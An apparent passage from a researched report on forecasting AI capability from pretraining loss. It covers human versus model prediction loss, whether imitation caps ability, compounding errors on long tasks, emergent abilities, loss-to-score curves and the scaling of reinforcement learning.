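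People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The researchers measured other models the same way to make the comparison fair. They describe the gap between people and models as much larger than half a bit per token, but don't claim to know the human loss precisely.

The errors go in both directions. The method underestimates everyone's loss because the sample contains so few wrong tokens. But some participants found the scoring confusing, and nobody could express a probability above 99%. Many people are also bad at putting numbers on their confidence, so the result may partly reflect a lack of practice with probabilities.

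As a rough check, Cover and King's bettors reached 1.3 bits per letter, which is 3.6 nats per token at four characters per token, or 4.3 at 4.79. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 on its own test text, which is a loss of 3.4 nats per token. The texts and alphabets differ, but the comparison also suggests that people predict text slightly worse than a very small language model and much worse than Chinchilla.

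### Better at prediction but not at work

GPT-Neo-125M could not have done any of the players' jobs. If forecasters had measured human prediction properly and used it as their threshold for transformative AI, they would have declared transformative AI several years too early. Even the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern used is close to the loss of Chinchilla, which did not transform the economy.

One reason is that a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to guess which one somebody else chose. Whether a letter uses "begin" or "start" makes little difference to its quality but a large difference to the loss. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a model trained on prediction has to use some of its capacity for details like this, which don't affect whether its own text makes sense.

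Models have also memorized more facts than people have. Web pages are full of names, places and standard phrases, which a model trained on millions of pages can often complete from memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests this may confound the comparison with people, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

The Direct Approach avoids this mistake, because it doesn't base its threshold on how well people predict text. In the worked example, a model has to come within 0.0044 nats of a perfect predictor, while people seem to be more than a nat away.

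But the human results also suggest that this is more than a model needs. People do scientific research and run companies despite being poor at predicting text, so a low prediction loss can't be necessary for such work. (The brain may predict language better than people can report in a betting game, but that wouldn't help anyone set a threshold from the reported figures.) A model that learns mainly by prediction may still need a much lower loss than a person to acquire the same abilities. How much lower has to be found empirically, because it can't be derived from the entropy of English or the human loss.

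## Does training on human text limit a model to human ability?

Language models already predict text better than people do, but because they learn mostly from text that people wrote, many people conclude that they can never do better work than people. AGI Friday's essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues against this view, which it describes as the belief that a model will tend to get no smarter than the smartest people whose writing it learned from.

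The belief that training on human text limits a model to human ability combines two claims. The first is that the prediction objective stops rewarding extra skill once a model reaches the human level. This is false, although the reward for superhuman skill can be tiny. The second is that text sampled from a perfect predictor would be only as good as the human text it was trained on. This is true in a narrow case that developers can partly avoid.

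### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the claim about training. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Anyone can write this list by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model sees the product first, so to predict the rest it has to factor the product, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for large numbers on an ordinary computer. The same is true of a list of hashes followed by their inputs. (A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to turn back into the text.)

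*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also gives more ordinary examples of how predicting text can be harder than writing it. Scientists get the results they report by running an experiment, while a model has to predict them from the preceding text. A person may spend an hour on a verse that a model has to predict with a fixed number of operations per token. Predicting which mistake someone will make can also take more understanding than making it.

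Some text that people upload to the internet records a program's skill rather than a person's. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. A model would need to play about as well as Stockfish to predict those moves accurately.

Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a mathematical truth that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that human brains also make predictions, and that perfectly predicting what reaches the retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only to rebut the argument that a model has no use for abilities people lack. Most of his critics agree with him on this narrower point.

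A more important objection for forecasting, from another commenter, is that there may be no reason to think a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, will ever get that good at prediction.

### How much loss is a superhuman skill worth?

Training favours a skill only if it lowers the average loss, which depends on how often the skill is useful. Factoring is a good test case because we can estimate what it's worth. If a model can only guess the digits of a 100-digit prime, each digit costs it about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the whole prime costs about 230. The other prime follows by division. Now suppose, generously, that a training set the size of Chinchilla's contains a million of these products. Learning to factor them would reduce the average loss by:

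$$\frac{230 \times 10^{6}}{1.4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.00016 \text{ nats per token}$$

This is about a thousandth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. It is less than 4% of the 0.0044 nats that remain at the threshold in the Direct Approach's worked example, so a model could reach that threshold without learning to factor anything. A real network probably couldn't learn to factor these numbers, because it does too little computation per token. A scaling law fitted to real networks would therefore include these digits in the irreducible loss, even though a predictor with unlimited computing power could work them out.

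*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too. The theory's predictions held on toy datasets, and Michaud and colleagues tentatively found a matching pattern in language models.

In this theory, a model that has learned the n most useful skills has a reducible loss proportional to n to the power −α. Suppose α is 0.35, close to the exponent for network size in the refitted Chinchilla formula, and each skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it is used. Halving the reducible loss then takes about seven times as many skills, and the rarest new skill is useful about a fourteenth as often as the rarest skill learned before. Training on the same text again doesn't solve this problem.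 *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to model repeated training data and assumes that repeated passes don't create new rare skills.

How often a skill comes up in training text may not be the only thing that determines whether a model learns it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes rival accounts in which some skills depend on others, so broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model might learn to predict experimental results this way, since the science and statistics it needs also help it predict textbooks, reviews and arguments. By contrast, almost nothing in ordinary text besides factorizations themselves would help a model learn to factor large numbers.

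*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) comes closest to measuring how much such structure matters. It compares identical networks trained to predict text either forwards or backwards. The probability of a whole text is the same whichever end you start from, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss in both directions. Any difference must come from how easily a network can learn each direction.

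Papadopoulos and colleagues trained networks of about 405 million parameters on about 27 billion tokens. In English, the loss was 2.880 nats per token when predicting text forwards and 2.902 backwards. In French, it was 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards. The gap between the two directions grew with the amount of context and was much smaller for very small networks, which suggests that it comes from long-range structure that only larger networks can use. The researchers also built an artificial dataset in which the gap is related to the difficulty of factoring.

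The English gap of 0.022 nats is less than 1% of the loss, but it's five times the reducible loss at the Direct Approach's threshold. Structure that barely affects a small model's loss could therefore make up much of what is left to learn near the threshold. The experiment can't measure how much, because it misses any structure that is equally hard to predict in both directions.

### Can a model outplay the people it learned from?

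Even if training rewards superhuman skill, a model that predicts people accurately will write like them, mistakes included. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose k experts are equally likely to answer any given question, and a model reproduces their combined answers exactly. If R is the average reward for an expert's answers, then:

$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

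When developers sample from the model's exact probabilities, it does as well as the average expert, so it can't beat the best one. They can instead lower the temperature τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model becomes nearly certain to choose its most likely answer.

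Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the other 60% divide evenly among six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates these players also blunders 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move gets a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and each blunder gets 0.1², or 0.01, so the model finds the best move 73% of the time. Near zero, it almost always finds the best move. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the blunders are split six ways.

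Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained networks of 50 million parameters, each on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the written moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each network from its results in 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish.

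At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the network with the cutoff of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. It also raised the share of positions in which the network chose Stockfish's preferred move from 23% to 30%. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one bad move, so avoiding a few of these moves can raise a rating a lot.

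(A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reports something similar for the Maia chess programs. Each learned from human games at one rating, and the weaker ones seem to play much better than the people they imitate.)

### When averaging fails

Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose 55% of players fall into the same trap and 45% find the right move. At a temperature near zero, the model falls into the trap every time, so it does worse than the average player.

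Zhang and colleagues think the third network didn't improve because the players' moves lacked variety. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 chose from a narrower range of moves than players rated up to 1000. You can think of a 1000-rated player as a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 doesn't seem to be random error, and the weaker player may not see what the stronger one sees. The researchers could measure variety only in common positions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

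In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then generated training text from simulated experts who each knew some of them. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

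This vote fails when people share the same mistakes, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In another experiment, each expert knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts but wrote more often about their own speciality. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes the same effect in ordinary language models, which answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. The effect fails on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where less knowledgeable people write more.

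Abreu and colleagues' hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where someone was born and another might know who founded that town, and the model was asked who founded the person's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters had learned almost all the separate facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Writing out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%.

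This exceeds what any one expert could do, but not what a person who had read both experts could do. Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman ability, the most demanding of which is beating the best person on every question. He thinks a model can reach the other grades through averaging and specialization, but that to reach this one it would have to combine different people's knowledge, notice patterns people miss, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In 2023 he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no person could.

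Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills out of their framework.

### The case for a limit

The remaining argument for a cap is that text contains few demonstrations of work above the level of the best experts, so a model that only imitates has few examples of such work to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training AI systems, argues that imitation can teach a model anything people can demonstrate, but nothing they can judge without being able to demonstrate, and that a model can at best become as good as the person it imitates.

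Training on human text does not always limit a model to human ability. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low temperature can outperform even a single demonstrator if that demonstrator's errors are random. The case for a limit is more convincing when the demonstrator makes the same errors consistently, or when a task needs a method the demonstrator has never thought of. For example, averaging over players' moves would not produce a move that none of them ever considers.

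The training text may include traces of better work, such as Stockfish's games or records of experiments. But a skill can appear in the text and still be hard to learn by prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. When long worked solutions are rare in the training data, learning the task by prediction alone takes extreme amounts of data or computation, but adding reinforcement learning makes it feasible. If something similar holds for research, a model trained only by prediction might fail to match even the experts whose work is in its training text.

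A model that only predicts text also gets no feedback on its own actions. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, defending an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, describes a chatbot playing chess that writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't. The chatbot continues as though this were true, and its moves get steadily worse, whereas a person would look at the board again. Others reply that a model with outside tools could also check the board, and that its errors won't necessarily accumulate.

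Psychologists have made a related argument that language models are better at imitation than innovation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* reports that researchers asked people and five language models how to draw a circle without a compass. Most people chose a round-bottomed teapot over a ruler. The models did about as well as people on imitation tasks, but worse on tasks like this one. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the test doesn't show whether they did worse because they learned by imitation or because they were still poor at predicting text.

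Recorded observations could make up for some of the missing feedback. Cunningham imagines a model trained on centuries of astronomical records, which might learn a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. The model would answer a question about where Venus will be on a given date as an astronomer would, but it might predict the position better if asked to complete a sentence reporting where someone observed Venus on that date. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a model could have an ability that never appears when it answers like a person. The model still couldn't choose which observations to make next, which is a large part of doing science.

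### What a limit would mean for a forecast

If imitation sets no limit, a model could do human-level work long before its text becomes indistinguishable from a person's. In the chess example with six blunders, predicting the players' moves with the exact probabilities gives a loss of 1.75 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the model play better but raises the loss to 1.98, because the model now gives too little probability to the players' blunders. By the Direct Approach's formula, an ideal judge who saw only positions like this would need seven or eight moves to tell the model from the players.

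This is another reason to treat the Direct Approach's threshold as an upper bound. If a model can do a job when its text passes as human for only a tenth of the length that the Direct Approach requires, the compute requirement falls by 5.6 orders of magnitude under the refitted constants. That would move the forecast date about eight years earlier if computing power grows fivefold a year. Nobody has measured the fraction for any actual job.

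If training on human text limits a model to human ability, lowering its loss brings its ability closer to that of the people who wrote the text, but never above it. Barnett and Besiroglu's method could still estimate when models will do human-level work, but not when they will surpass the best researchers, however much compute the forecast assumes.

A limit at the level of the best expert in each field might not matter much for transformative AI. One model with the skills of every specialist would be more capable than any one person, and a company could run many copies of it. A limit at the level of the typical author would matter far more, because most people who write about a subject couldn't advance it.

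By 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought the question of what a pure text predictor could do had little practical importance, because developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback. The question still matters for forecasts that measure progress only by pretraining loss.

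## Does a lower loss bring a predictable gain in capability?

Loss is useful for forecasting capability only if the gain in capability from a given fall in loss is predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the gains in capability don't have to shrink too, because a small improvement at each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of finishing it.

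### How small errors add up

Consider a task with n steps in which a single mistake means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, it completes the task with probability p^n. The length of task that it completes with probability s is therefore:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Suppose a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong, and its errors are independent. With a 1% error rate per step, it completes about half of all 69-step tasks. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it completes about half of all 693-step tasks, but its score on a test of single steps rises only from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

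Longer tasks still require much more compute under this formula, because doubling the task length means halving the error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling would take about 50 times as much compute according to the refitted Chinchilla formula, or about 2.4 years if computing power grew fivefold a year. By early 2025, METR had found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months, so errors on its tasks must have fallen much faster than the reducible loss. Some of this improvement presumably came from training after pretraining.

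Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can keep doing a task correctly when it needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

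All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best one had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to get at least 4.5% of steps wrong to do this badly. The larger models lasted much longer than the smaller ones, but a test of only the first step would have shown almost no difference between most of the models.

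Differences in per-step accuracy are even harder to see among stronger models that reason before answering. When these models received many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, their error rates were about 0.01% and 0.05% per step. A test of 1,000 separate steps could easily find no mistakes by either model.

### Do errors occur independently?

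The formula assumes a constant error rate, but in the running-total experiment the rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes these models made.

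You might expect this from a model trained to predict text, since a document full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum. The effect disappeared in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

A model that notices and repairs its mistakes could finish much longer tasks than the formula predicts. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 2,518 recorded runs in which AI systems often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey on long tasks, concludes that the assumption of independent errors is a useful baseline but not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

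Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. If the chance is constant, each AI system has a half-life, the task length it completes half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system should then complete 80% of tasks that are about 32% as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes, or 25% as long, for 80%.

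In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, T is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is lower. The estimates of k for AI systems were mostly around 0.6.

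A system that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 99% of nine-minute tasks if its failure rate were constant, but if k is 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than this one and gives a task length for 99% success about 20 times as long, so Ord considers the true length deeply uncertain.

Even the falling failure rate may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 50% chance, the average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though each task's failure rate is constant.

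Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this kind, however accurate, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, because if a system that succeeds once at a task nearly always succeeds again, most of the variation comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance. METR's repeated runs suggest that the failure rate rises within a task for several of the strongest systems, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer of METR's two datasets, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

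A rising rate could mean that errors lead to more errors, as in the running-total experiment, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Zhao points out that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell the two explanations apart.

### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argues that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Common cases are multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples, where models score no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly.

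In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. For example, a test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If the probability of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% and then to 35%. The score alone would show a sudden jump, even though the probability per token rises steadily.

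This helps a forecaster who can measure the probability per token. But the jump still matters, because an employer may have no use for a calculation that is 70% correct.

Some jumps remain even when researchers change the scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that certain abilities appear only when the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the score is continuous. They conclude that the trend among models with higher losses isn't enough to predict these abilities. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Sometimes training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

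*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training while the loss fell smoothly. The researchers could make an ability appear earlier by altering a small number of attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use. This is evidence that the abrupt gains come from changes in these heads.

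Michaud and colleagues theorize that networks learn separate skills in order of usefulness. This would explain how the total loss can fall smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly, since a language model learns so many skills. If so, the loss is a rough measure of how much a model has learned, but it can't be used to tell whether the model has learned a particular skill.

### Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

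Loss could still be a good measure of ability if models with equal losses performed equally well. Du and colleagues found that they did, even when the models differed in size and amount of training data, as long as they shared the same text corpus, tokenizer and architecture.

More recent work suggests that only the text has to stay fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their networks and tokenizers differ. It adds that this holds even when the abilities are hard to predict. A developer could therefore use small models to compare two network designs by their loss, without knowing what a model with a much lower loss could do.

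*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found something similar across several ways of making limited training data go further. Average test accuracy followed a single curve against loss, whatever the model size or method. For programming, maths and trivia questions that smaller models almost never answer correctly, the researchers instead measured how well a model predicted the correct answer. These results also fell on one curve. But predicting a given answer is easier than producing it, so this curve doesn't show when a model will start solving the problems.

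In practice, developers do change their training data. Researchers can compare models trained on different text only if they measure the models' losses on the same validation set, and Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the choice of set can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training collection seemed better when they measured loss on web text, and another did when they measured it on computer code.

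Loss may also become a less reliable guide to capability as it approaches its minimum. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found three cases in which models with the same loss performed differently on downstream tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones, models trained for longer kept improving after their loss had stopped falling, and standard training worked better than an adversarial method. The differences were greatest when the loss was close to its minimum, where further improvement could hardly show up in the loss.

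That is a particular problem for the Direct Approach, because its threshold is within 0.0044 nats of the assumed entropy of human text. The 2022 experiments reached their minimum loss with much smaller models, so it isn't clear how large the differences would be at that threshold.

An average loss can also fail to reflect an ability that long tasks require. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models with seemingly minor design differences and found that pretraining loss, and even the loss from a later stage of training on long texts, poorly predicted how well the models could use long texts. This may not contradict the evidence for a single curve, because that evidence mostly concerns abilities that involve short passages.

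Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. A model that gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right but is always 99.9% confident would have a loss of 0.69 nats, about the same as if it gave both answers a probability of 50%. A model that gets only 80% right but is always 80% confident would have a lower loss of 0.50 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off between confidence and accuracy and shows that choosing the model with lower perplexity will not always select the more accurate one.

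### From loss to a test score

Despite these exceptions, loss often tracks test scores closely. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' average scores with their loss in bits per character and found a nearly linear relationship. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and −0.89 for the exam questions in MMLU. When the researchers measured loss on textbooks instead of web pages, the correlation with MMLU strengthened to −0.93.

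A correlation of −0.89 means that loss accounts for about 79% of the variation in scores between models. That is strong, but the relationship can't stay linear indefinitely. A straight line through the MMLU scores and predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla would pass 100% while about 0.05 nats of reducible loss remained.

To avoid such impossible scores, forecasters often use a curve that levels off. They first use the scaling law to predict a future model's loss from its compute. They then fit a second curve to existing models' scores and use it to convert the predicted loss into a score. A common form of the second curve is:

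$$\text{score}(L) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{a(L-m)}}$$

Here c is the score from guessing, m is the loss at which a model scores halfway between c and a perfect score, and a determines how steep the curve is. *SuperValid* (2026) fits a separate curve of this type to each subject, using text that the researchers designed to reflect that subject.

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.026 nats lower than Gopher's, and its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. At that rate, an error of 0.03 nats, the size of the standard error on E, would change the predicted score by about nine points.

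The method also assumes that average loss is enough to predict every score, and that the second curve has the right shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises both assumptions as too rigid. It instead trains a separate network on a model's past scores and the model's loss on each token, so the predictions can reflect changes that don't show up in the average.

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to test how often simple curves work. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with lower loss, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much from model to model, or showed no trend.

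The result for a task could also depend on how the experiment was set up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's models showed an irregular trend, while another's followed a clean curve. The first group gave its models fewer answers to choose from, which may partly explain the difference.

The other 61% of tasks may still be predictable in principle. Tasks with a sudden jump count as irregular even though larger models get better at them. In one case, there seemed to be no trend only because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods might make more tasks predictable. Still, the finding means that a forecaster can't assume a simple curve will fit a new task just because it fit a familiar one.

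### How far can the curve be extended?

A curve can fit existing models very well and still give wrong predictions soon afterwards. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of an open model with 7 billion parameters and used them to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the curve based on loss fitted the early steps well but overestimated final accuracy by about nine percentage points.

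This was an extrapolation to about 18 times the compute. The refitted requirement in the Direct Approach's worked example is about 500 million times Chinchilla's compute. The researchers did much better with a measure based on expert solutions to the test problems, which was off by about 0.3 points. To use such a measure, a forecaster needs expert solutions to the task they want to predict.

*Predict before you train* (2026) compared 141 trained versions of particle physics models and found that those with lower pretraining loss did better on two later tasks. This lets physicists estimate how much compute they need for a given level of performance on those tasks. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that loss alone can predict performance on new physics questions.

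Forecasters can't fit the second curve, from loss to score, for an ability that no model yet has. Suppose every existing model has a loss of at least 2.00 and scores about 25% on a hard four-choice exam, no better than guessing. With 1,000 questions, the standard error on each score is about 1.4 points. Two steep curves, one reaching the halfway score at a loss of 1.90 and the other at 1.84, would both fit these results.

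Under the refitted scaling law, a model needs about two orders of magnitude more compute to lower its loss from 2.00 to 1.90, and about five to lower it from 2.00 to 1.84. If computing power grows fivefold a year, models would reach those two losses about four and a half years apart. More tests of the existing models wouldn't help much unless they revealed some early sign of the ability, and for transformative AI there isn't even an agreed test.

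Forecasters could try to avoid this problem by measuring how reliably models perform the individual steps of a large project, then using the compounding formula to work out when models could finish it. But if the project had 100,000 steps, a 50% chance of success would require an error rate of about one in 144,000 steps. Measuring a rate that low would take more steps than the project itself, and the forecast would still be wrong if errors made later errors more likely or if the model could correct its mistakes.

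## What happens to the link when reinforcement learning and inference compute are added?

Forecasters who use a curve to predict test scores from pretraining loss assume that a model gets its abilities from pretraining. Since about September 2024, AI companies have also improved their models a great deal after pretraining. They train the models further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let the finished models write long chains of reasoning before answering.

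These methods can raise a model's test scores without lowering its pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes a complete solution y to a problem x, and a program gives it a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ to increase the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

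Here π_θ is the probability distribution from which the model draws its solutions. This formula doesn't reward the model for predicting human text, so the model can get better at maths while its predictions of web pages stay the same or get worse. Longer reasoning doesn't change the parameters.

### A scaling curve for reward

Forecasters would like a law for reinforcement learning as useful as the one for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They found that a model's pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C spent on reinforcement learning grows:

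$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the plateau that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

For their best training recipe, B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute.

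Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. A similar forecast worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, which surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

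The plateau depends on how developers train the model. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the plateau, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, but the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place. Allowing longer solutions slowed the early gains but raised the plateau.

The curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so a forecaster can use it to predict the end of a run from its beginning, but not the plateau of a model with ten times as much pretraining. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data to future work.

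Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs end long before the plateau, so several research groups use a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. The curve with a plateau and the straight line both fit the data almost perfectly. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable for maths and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

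Doubling the compute does little to distinguish an S-curve from a straight line in log compute. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a plateau of 60% and has reached the midpoint at 40%. With B = 2, the S-curve predicts 52% after a doubling, and a line with the same slope at the midpoint predicts 54%. After a tenfold increase, the S-curve predicts 60% and the line predicts 86%.

### How much can a reward teach?

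Reinforcement learning may also be a very slow way to learn. Toby Ord argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by comparing how much information a model receives for each token it processes.

If all tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry a little over 16 bits of information. A trained model can already guess most of what comes next, so Ord estimates that it gains at most about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before finding out whether its answer was right, which gives it at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, so it learns at most a millionth of a bit from each.

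A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99%, the average falls to about 0.08 bits because success is almost certain. Training a model to be very reliable therefore provides little information per attempt.

Ord cautions that his figures are ceilings on what a model can learn, and that developers can raise them by rewarding partial success. Some bits are also worth more than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a program works, but much of pretraining loss comes from less useful details, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The ratio of a million to one therefore probably greatly overstates the practical difference.

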